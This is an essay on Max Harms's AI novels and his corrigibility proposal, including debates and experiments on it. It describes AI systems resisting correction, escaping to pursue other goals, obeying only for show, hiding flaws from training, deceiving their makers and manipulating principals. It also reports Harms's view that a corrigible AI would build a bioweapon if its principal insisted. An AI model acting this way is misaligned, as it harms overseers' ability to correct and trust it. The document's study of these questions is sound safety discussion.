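The scientists in *Crystal Society* make the same mistake when they put Sacrifice, the obedient thread, among siblings with other goals, who kill her. Harms wrote this years before he proposed CAST, but it is close to what he now expects of a mind that is only slightly corrigible. He expects such a mind to try to get rid of its corrigibility to protect its other goals.

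Harms has a similar complaint about training chatbots to be "helpful, harmless and honest", a formula he associates with the AI company Anthropic. Someone might ask an AI for help setting up a laboratory to make vaccines against engineered viruses. Helping could save lives or give a terrorist a laboratory, and the AI can't tell from the three adjectives which risk to take. Harms would have it refer the question to its principal. He expects a corrigible AI to be honest and mostly harmless anyway, because its principal can't correct it if they are misinformed or dead.

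His other reason is that he believes corrigibility is one fairly simple idea, so training has a better chance of getting close to it than to human values. Those values include blue skies, lazy afternoons and jokes, and an AI that learned nearly all of them might still build a future without the rest.

### What a corrigible machine would have told Gallo

Harms didn't apply CAST to the trilogy in either conversation, but his definition suggests how a corrigible machine would have handled the crisis in the first chapter, when Dream saves the siblings by inventing a repair.

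A corrigible AI in Dream's place would also speak up, but it would tell Gallo what she doesn't know: Sacrifice is dead, the robot has a thread called Safety that the team's tests have missed, and the earlier threads' memories are still in Body, where the next group can read them. If the AI thought disconnection was a mistake, it might say that too, but it would still let Gallo disconnect it.

The warning about the memories would probably help the scientists most, because they have restarted twice without fixing this problem. Obedience alone wouldn't have produced the warning, since nobody in the laboratory knows to ask for it.

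Gallo would still need a way to tell such a machine from a good liar. Harms suggests training an AI on many recorded examples of corrigible behaviour and rewarding it for choosing the same actions. He told 80,000 Hours that developers should put it in real situations and not trust what it says about itself. Even this isn't enough if the situation is too easy, as when the robot passed Slovinsky's raised-arms test because the siblings gave up nothing by obeying.

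A better test would offer the machine something it could get only by being incorrigible. Harms recommends fake escape routes for this purpose, and he hopes that a corrigible AI would report any real ones it found. In the novels, by contrast, Dream tells his siblings when he finds a gap in the web filter.

### Would nearly corrigible be good enough?

Harms doesn't expect anyone to make an AI perfectly corrigible. He hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would point out its own flaws, or at least let people look for them, so that its makers could improve it a little at a time. Few other goals work like this, because an AI that wants something close to what people want will usually resist having the difference corrected.

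In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms described an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and 1 per cent interested in paperclips. It could help the engineers remove its interest in paperclips, in line with its corrigible part, or it could escape and make paperclips. When the interviewer asked which part would win, Harms said you don't know, and that anybody who tries this is endangering everyone on Earth.

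A 99 per cent weight on corrigibility may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose staying in the laboratory scores 1 for corrigibility and 0 for paperclips, while escaping scores 0 for corrigibility and 1,000 for paperclips. With weights of 0.99 for corrigibility and 0.01 for paperclips, staying totals 0.99 and escaping totals 10, so the AI escapes. It might have stayed while it was too weak to make many paperclips, so the engineers could have learned little from its good behaviour at that stage about what it would do later.

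Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that training an AI to be good at difficult tasks also teaches it to protect itself and keep hold of whatever helps it succeed. A corrigible AI must make an exception to these habits whenever its principal wants to change it, and he compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic while insisting that it get one sum wrong. The exception is likely to disappear when the AI meets problems unlike those in its training. Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against his plan. He thinks an AI might learn to treat its principal as a special case, but he doesn't know whether that would be stronger than the habits it has to override.

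### What Gillen changed

Harms used to describe his hope with an image from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a nearly corrigible AI is like a ball rolling down the side of a basin towards full corrigibility at the bottom. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, persuaded him that this makes the process look too easy. A ball rolls by itself, but people have to find an AI's flaws and change it in the right direction. They also can't be sure that a little extra training will change its behaviour only a little, so a repair could knock the ball out of the basin.

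Gillen argued against Harms in the *Doom Debates* episode, although Shapira had to make many of his points for him because Gillen's internet connection kept failing. Gillen agreed that corrigibility would be a better target than human values if engineers knew how to hit it, because it would leave room for mistakes. But he objected to the plan of finding flaws and patching them, and Harms largely conceded the point. Engineers can add training examples until an AI stops doing something worrying, but this may only teach it to hide the problem.

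Something similar happened in Rome, where the scientists rebuilt the threads that refused orders and got a second group that obeyed only for show.

Gillen also doubted the argument from simplicity. Training tends to reach some solutions before others, and what seems simple to Harms may not be what it reaches first. Harms replied that he was only comparing corrigibility with the alternatives. He argued that moral philosophy is much more complicated, and that simpler goals, such as making as many diamonds as possible, would get everyone killed.

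This defence is modest, and so are Harms's hopes for the whole plan. He told Shapira that he would rather nobody built a superintelligent AI at all. He also said that even if he persuaded the big companies to adopt CAST, he would expect things to go about as badly as before, because so many other problems would remain.

### A formula that rewarded disaster

Harms had also tried to express corrigibility mathematically, by having the AI maximise its principal's power. His formula measured how much difference a person's orders made. Suppose a woman wants tea. The formula imagines her ordering coffee instead and asks how much a coffee lover would like the result. It then subtracts how much the same coffee lover would like what happens when she orders tea:

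power = coffee lover's score if she orders coffee − coffee lover's score if she orders tea

If coffee is worth 1 to a coffee lover and tea is worth 0, an AI that brings whatever she orders earns 1 − 0 = 1. But a clever AI can tell that she really wants tea. It could bring coffee when she orders coffee and burn her house down when she orders tea. If a coffee lover scores the fire at −100, this AI earns 1 − (−100) = 101.

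The full formula averages over many pairs of wishes. When both wishes in a pair are the same, the two terms cancel, so the AI loses no points for the fire. People usually order what they want, so the AI would often burn houses down.

Harms noticed the error in 2025, the year after he published the formula, and told his readers to treat it as a warning. None of the other researchers who read his work seem to have noticed it. The idea of corrigibility doesn't depend on this formula, but the mistake shows how easily a goal that sounds safe could go wrong, even when its author has spent years thinking about the danger.

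### *Red Heart*

In November 2025, Harms published *Red Heart*, a novel about an AI built to this plan. It takes place in an alternative present in which the Chinese government decided in the late 2010s to build a human-level AI in secret. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, Chen Bai, a CIA spy, poses as an alignment expert to get a job at the laboratory, which is hidden in the mountains of Guizhou. There he meets the AI, Yunna.

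Lunt's *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* describes a scene in which the main character says something embarrassing to Yunna and asks her not to tell her principal. She replies that she will tell him about both the remark and the request. Face would have behaved differently, because she told people in Rome whatever would make them like her, and a shared secret would have helped her start a friendship. Yunna's openness protects her principal but makes it dangerous for others to confide in her.

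Lunt had read the trilogy too, and counts it among his favourite series. He called *Crystal Society* a masterclass in how different kinds of minds behave, and he found *Red Heart* more believable than other stories about AI catastrophe. His main doubts were about having a nearly superhuman AI so soon, which seemed a bigger leap in 2025 than it does now, and about how anyone would instil corrigibility when nobody knows how to instil any particular value.

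Harms wanted *Red Heart* to stay close to existing technology, and its premise has no alien crystals. He told Shapira that *Crystal Society* was the wilder and more indulgent of the two books. He admits to one large departure from reality in *Red Heart*: he doesn't think the Chinese government is worried enough about AI to build a machine like Yunna.

The trilogy may still be more convincing about what can go wrong inside a mind, because its story can begin without anyone in Rome solving the alignment problem, while the researchers in *Red Heart* have to get at least close to a solution. But Yunna better shows how a corrigible AI might treat the people around it, which the trilogy can't show because Sacrifice is already dead.

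Bai comes to worry that both the Chinese and the Americans see Yunna as a mere tool, and he must consider whether he owes her his loyalty. Under CAST, she is supposed to be a tool. A perfectly corrigible machine would have no side for him to take, so his dilemma suggests either that he has misunderstood her or that the plan hasn't quite worked.

### Whom should it obey?

A corrigible AI leaves moral judgment to its principal. If the principal ordered a biological weapon, Harms thinks the AI should check several times that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. He accepts that this makes misuse a serious danger, and says people should abandon the plan if they can't find a trustworthy principal. One of his suggestions is that the principal be a group of about five wise and stable people, chosen by different governments, and that the AI answer to their consensus.

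Ordinary users needn't have the same power. A company could be the principal and tell its AI to help customers, but the AI could still refuse to make a weapon for one of them. If a customer claimed to be the head of the company, the AI should treat the claim as evidence, not proof.

In Rome, it is hard to say who the principal would be. If Naresh wanted to run more tests while Gallo wanted to shut the robot down, a corrigible Socrates would need to know whose instructions to follow. CAST can't settle this, so the university would have to decide before switching the robot on.

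Serving even a single principal could be a problem, because an AI can change what that person wants. Face does this to Naresh with flattery, which a corrigible AI would have to avoid. But a very clever AI might know two honest arguments that would lead him to opposite conclusions, and it would choose his opinion by choosing which one to mention first. Harms considers manipulation the hardest part of the theory, and he hasn't solved it.

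### Has anyone tested it?

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) adapted the plan to the kind of large models companies now build. But in October 2025 Harms told 80,000 Hours that researchers had done basically no experiments on corrigibility. He wanted somebody to write a benchmark, a set of short scenes for scoring how corrigibly different models behave, and thought one person could do it. He also wanted to explain the idea to many ordinary people and ask them what a corrigible agent would do in various situations. If even thoughtful people gave widely different answers, he would doubt that corrigibility was a single idea.

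That same month, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) reported experiments with a different approach, which turns almost any goal into a corrigible version of itself.

The AI chooses each action by predicting the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal without losing any reward. Because the prediction already assumes the changes won't happen, the AI gains nothing by actually blocking them. It also considers only the immediate reward, so it has no reason to prepare for later attempts to change it.

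Hudson found that this produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based simulations and in language models given the goal in a prompt. These experiments don't test CAST, since they combine corrigibility with other goals, which Harms thinks is dangerous. If the method also works for much more capable systems, his rule against other goals may be stricter than necessary. The language model results are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because a model can follow a prompt that describes corrigible behaviour without having that goal itself, as the siblings could probably have done for Slovinsky.

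## How did readers receive the novels, and did they change anyone's mind about AI?

*Crystal Society* found some of its first readers on LessWrong. In January 2016 someone recommended it in an open thread there, in nearly the same words as Kaj Sotala's Goodreads review, and linked to a review by a reader called Brienne. Another commenter replied that the review was a bit scary and the economics on the novel's home page was very short-sighted, but said they probably needed to read the book anyway.

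Two days after the recommendation, another user wrote a separate post about the novel, with a few lines of praise and the blurb. Several people downvoted it. Those who explained why said that the post added nothing, that it belonged in an open thread, or that they distrusted the man who wrote the post. None of them attacked the novel, and one called the story interesting.

The Methods of Rationality Podcast, which calls itself the internet's first source of rationalist fiction in audio, later made an audio version of *Crystal Society* and released episode 29, the epilogue, on May 29, 2019. That October, the Goodreads reviewer Max, who preferred listening to reading, said the podcast had recorded only two-thirds of the story. Max may not have known about the later episodes, or the podcast may have left some chapters out.

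Eliezer Yudkowsky called the series one of the very few AI stories that are "not bloody stupid". Rob Wiblin quoted this when he interviewed Harms for 80,000 Hours, without saying when or where Yudkowsky had written it. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, where Harms works, so he isn't a disinterested critic.

When Wiblin asked what was good about the series, Harms said that other authors often make their robots cold and logical as a contrast to people, while Anthropic's model Claude is nothing like that. *Crystal Society* only partly avoids this portrayal. Socrates talks in a flat voice, and Face calculates the effect of nearly everything she has him say, but she also panics, gets bored and enjoys herself.

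### A strong first half

Sotala gave the first half of the novel five stars and the second half three. He was sorry to leave the AI's internal politics for a plot he thought resembled many other science-fiction stories. Many Goodreads reviewers felt the same. Daniel Grey read the first half in a day but took nearly a month to read the second. Eva forced herself through everything after the opening part, and ConciseAlan liked the first third so much better than the rest that they probably wouldn't continue the series.

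In 2017, a reader called Karl suggested that the opening works so well because putting many minds in one body makes it easy to bring any two characters together, as the school Hogwarts does in the Harry Potter books. This may also explain the disappointment. In Rome, Wiki and Face can quarrel over any sentence that Body is about to say, and the wrong sentence could get them all killed. After the escape, more of the robot's problems lie outside its head, so Harms has fewer chances to write such scenes.

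Readers disagree about which parts of the book are better. Christopher Galias nearly gave up a quarter of the way in, partly because the AI seemed too human, but thought the half that followed was the strongest part. Senzanom complained that Harms spends much of the first hundred pages explaining things, but conceded that a narrator who knows nothing about the world gives him a reason to. Grace found the later part different but wasn't disappointed by it.

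### Pace, prose and sex

Chris, the reader who objected to the pages on web technology, thought a decent editor could have cut the book to 250 pages and made him want the sequel. Jon Norimann wrote on Goodreads in 2024 that it lacked focus and that there were better ways to spend the seven or eight hours it takes to read. Hadas Sloin gave it five stars but still described the plot as long periods of stasis broken by sudden, enormous events. Harms admits he put little effort into self-publishing the book, so the lack of editing isn't surprising. Eva kept noticing spelling and grammar mistakes, especially "it's" for "its".

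Maja, who read the novel aloud with a friend and argued about it as they went, called the prose functional but not especially beautiful. She found many of the human characters one-dimensional and thought Harms was right to write from the AI's point of view, because he does it better. One reviewer of *Crystal Mentality* also wanted livelier human characters, and another found the dialogue unnatural but finished the book in three nights. Eric Herboso, however, thought each character felt distinct and alive, which he had rarely found in hard science fiction.

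Maja also disliked what she called the author's obsession with sex and pornography. She objected to sweeping claims about humanity that the book seemed to present as fact, such as that all friendships turn sexual. Face learned about human bodies from pornography and could easily have drawn the wrong conclusions. But a reader can only take the claims as her mistakes if something in the story shows they are wrong, and Maja evidently found nothing that did.

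Bria, by contrast, listed "hot robot sex" among the reasons she was bound to love the book, along with its many references to her own circle's favourite jokes and ideas. Herboso liked the novel even more than she did, but he would have cut some of these references because he thought they served only to show that the author knew them. Readers outside that circle were presumably less patient with the references.

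Ajam objected that Harms had filled one mind with smaller ones, thought the book "neither original nor realistic", and called it a knock-off of *Inside Out* with added teenage angst. Harms began writing the year before the film came out, so the charge of copying is unfair. It is harder to dismiss the complaint that the siblings are too much like teenagers, particularly in the scenes where Dream sulks.

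Many more reviewers praised the novel's realism, at first by comparing it with other writers' fiction. Herboso, who wrote before the sequels came out, had expected another AI that was either a human in disguise or an incomprehensible monster, and thought Harms had found a believable middle path. In 2023 Max Savenkov similarly contrasted the siblings with the robots of *Sea of Rust*, who struck him as metal humans. By November 2025 readers could also compare the novel with the chatbots they used every day, and with Harms's own *Red Heart*, which the blog Bayesian Investor called more interesting and more realistic than *Crystal Society*.

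Srdjan, who reviewed *Red Heart* on Goodreads a month later, preferred the trilogy, though he remembered it only hazily as a story about artificial minds fighting for dominance while humanity quickly loses power. He thought the subject was interesting enough that Harms didn't have to handle it very well. *Red Heart* seemed smaller to him because its hero changes little, while Face grows from an infant into a god.

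### What the ratings show

Goodreads users have rated the first novel far more often than the others.

| Novel | Ratings | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Crystal Society*, March 2026 | 815 | 323 | 316 | 129 | 33 | 14 |
| *Crystal Mentality*, March 2026 | 300 | 124 | 126 | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| *Red Heart*, May 2026 | 43 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

*Crystal Society* averages about 4.1 stars out of five on Goodreads, with 39 per cent of readers giving it five stars and 38 per cent giving it four. The second novel, *Crystal Mentality*, is rated slightly higher. Its Goodreads quotes page still listed an average of 4.22 from 300 ratings in June 2026.

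The sequel's higher average rating may only reflect who read it, since few people who hated the first book would have gone on to a second one of about the same length. Without its 47 one- and two-star ratings, *Crystal Society* averages 4.25, slightly above the sequel. Among individual reviewers, Tony thought *Crystal Mentality* was vastly better than the first book, while Sloin liked it much less.

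*Crystal Eternity* seems to have disappointed more people. In September 2020, a reader who had enjoyed the second volume wrote that they were tempted by the third "despite the subpar reviews". Sebastian, who had read all three by October 2018, felt that the first built a new world in his mind, while the other two only told him what happened in it.

Lunt takes the trilogy's small readership as evidence against the theory that good work always finds an audience. He allows that the theory may hold for people with ordinary tastes, but he thinks unusually logical readers will find that many of the books they would love are obscure. His view fits the novel's history fairly well, since many of its admirers like what would put other people off. We can't infer from this how many people have read the novel, because anyone can download it free and never rate it.

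### Did the novels bring people into AI safety?

In an essay published in November 2025, on the day *Red Heart* came out, Harms wrote that several people working on AI safety had credited *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the danger and changing their lives. He also told 80,000 Hours that a decent number of people say they entered the field because of his fiction. He didn't name them or say how many.

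One reader commented under the essay that the trilogy was the major reason they became concerned about AI safety, because it had helped them with a few important concepts. The main one was the difference between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, roughly the difference between thinking faster and having thoughts that a slower mind would never reach. This led the reader to the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Harms replied that it was lovely to find yet another person who had benefited from his stories.

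This comment is better evidence than a general claim that the book changed someone's life, because the reader names the idea that made the difference and says what they did next. But it doesn't show whether the reader would have discovered Bostrom a year later without the novel. That is quite likely for anyone who found the novel through LessWrong, where people were already discussing the dangers of AI.

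People who say a book changed their lives are much more likely to write to its author than people who felt no different after reading it, so Harms can't tell from the letters he gets how many readers were unaffected. It would be more informative to ask a few hundred people for their views on AI, give half of them the novel, and ask them all again six months later. Even that experiment might miss the most important effect if only one reader in a thousand goes on to do valuable research.

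Reviewers on Goodreads rarely say that the book made them worry about AI, and more often say that it made them think about people. The reader who asked in June 2021 why the siblings create equal partners had doubted that Internal Family Systems, with its separate inner people, was useful or interesting. The novel changed this reader's mind. It seemed to show how one person might care more about social life than another because their version of Face was stronger. Petar Stoykov, writing in Bulgarian, compared the siblings to the part of us that wants to diet and the part that wants a wafer now. In January 2026 a Catalan reviewer recommended the book to anyone fascinated by patients whose brain halves have been surgically separated.

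Perhaps this is because readers like the quarrels inside Body best. People who skip or skim the later chapters will get a good account of how an AI might deceive its guards, but they may miss much of what happens once its parts no longer need one another.

### The Harry Potter comparison

Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) has a stronger claim to have brought people into the field. Harms names the researchers Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász among the people for whom it was central to getting involved in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

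A commenter on his essay recalled a 2014 reunion of CFAR, an organisation that teaches clear thinking. A group there was looking for questions that would split the participants in half, and the first that worked was whether they had come because of HPMOR.

That is a remarkable result for fan fiction. Still, the question was about why people had come to a reunion, and many of them may have had no connection to AI research. Yudkowsky's readers were also far more likely than other people to attend.

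In late 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy studied the subject more systematically by surveying about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work for the long-term future, about what had drawn them in. HPMOR was important enough as a route into these ideas that Open Philanthropy treated it separately in the survey. But it invited the participants because of what they were already doing or might do, so we can't use their answers to estimate how often reading the story leads to such work.

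As an invented example, suppose 20 of those 200 people came because of a story that 200,000 people had read, and two came because of a novel that 5,000 had read. The novel would have been four times as likely to recruit each reader, but the story would have supplied ten times as many recruits. *Crystal Society* could therefore be unusually persuasive and still matter much less to the field than HPMOR.

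Harms isn't sure how much HPMOR mattered. He is sceptical of the view that it did more to build the rationality community than Yudkowsky's essay series, *The Sequences*. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and when other people tell him how they got involved, he sees no obvious tendency either way. He also wonders whether his childhood love of *Dune* made him a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to take people beyond their present limits), or whether he was born with a temperament that would have led him to both.

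### Why a story might persuade better than an argument

Harms gives several reasons to expect fiction to change minds. One, which he also described to 80,000 Hours, is that concrete details are persuasive. He once told an important person at a party that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World, a claim he had read in a science-fiction novel a few years earlier and at some point had started to believe.

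He also thinks readers are less defensive about fiction. Several characters in *Red Heart* are Chinese communists, and Harms, who isn't one, felt no need to refute them in the novel. An essay setting out their views might have prompted readers to argue back. *Crystal Society* similarly gets readers to side with Face, though few of them would finish an essay arguing that a machine should lie to its makers.

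Harms also points out that people can finish 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend, while most will never read 300 pages of dry non-fiction in a row. He knows many people without technical training who read all of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, but would never have read a paper half as long. Fiction has this advantage only if the story holds readers' interest. *Crystal Society* held Daniel Grey's interest in its first half but not in its second.

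People argue about whether some present-day models really want power or are only playing a role. Harms says a novelist can also make one of the answers true and explore what follows. He does this in *Crystal Society* by showing us Face's thoughts, so readers know that she has goals and isn't just imitating a machine that has them. A scientist studying a real model would have to take seriously the possibility that it was only imitating one.

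Harms thinks most people respond more to what is funny, exciting or cool than to data. One of his commenters warned that stories persuade best when they aren't obviously trying to teach, and said many people complain that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* obviously is trying to.

### Is a novel evidence of anything?

Harms's reasons explain why people believe stories, but they don't justify that belief. Face deceives Naresh because Harms decided she would, and he could just as easily have let Naresh catch her. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence.

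Wiblin put a milder version of the objection to Harms on 80,000 Hours, suggesting that people may think about an AI takeover more than it deserves because the idea is gripping. He also asked whether spending five or ten hours in a novel might convince someone of false things. Harms replied that any conversation carries this risk, and that he wants sceptical readers. He cares more that they think hard about AI than that they agree with him, because someone who reaches the right conclusion for bad reasons may later abandon it and start a company like OpenAI.

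In his essay, Harms puts more of the responsibility on authors. The danger is background errors that readers can't recognise, such as the idea that a silencer makes a gun quiet. Fire-breathing dragons don't need a biological explanation, because everyone knows that dragons are made up. He thinks writers should correct their own biases and then those of the story, so that readers get better at predicting the real world. He also advises writers to draw attention to whatever they are unsure of, and to let readers think about it before the story gives an answer.

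*Crystal Society* follows this advice in places. Naresh and the siblings disagree about whether deleting a thread kills anyone, and readers can decide for themselves. The crystal is also plainly an invention. It is harder to tell whether Harms invented strength, the siblings' currency. The June 2021 reviewer on Goodreads wondered whether it came from something machine-learning programs really do, and thought the author obviously worked in the field. Harms's expertise makes the novel better, but also makes it harder for newcomers to tell which parts he made up.

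The January 2025 reviewer who took *Crystal Mentality* as a warning also told readers that they could learn from it about changes under way in real AI laboratories, and said that those laboratories had far less security than Crystal had to overcome. The security claim may be true, but someone would have to examine the laboratories to confirm it, because a novel isn't evidence of how secure they are.

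Harms's best example of fiction doing good includes a check of this kind. In 1983, after watching *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer, Ronald Reagan ordered a review of national security. The review found that the problem was much worse than he had thought, and new rules against hacking followed. Reagan therefore had evidence from the review on the question the film had raised. Harms also suggests that Reagan may have supported a missile-defence programme partly because it resembled a weapon in a 1940 film in which he had starred. If he relied on that film for evidence, he would have been making a far more expensive version of Harms's mistake about Disney World.
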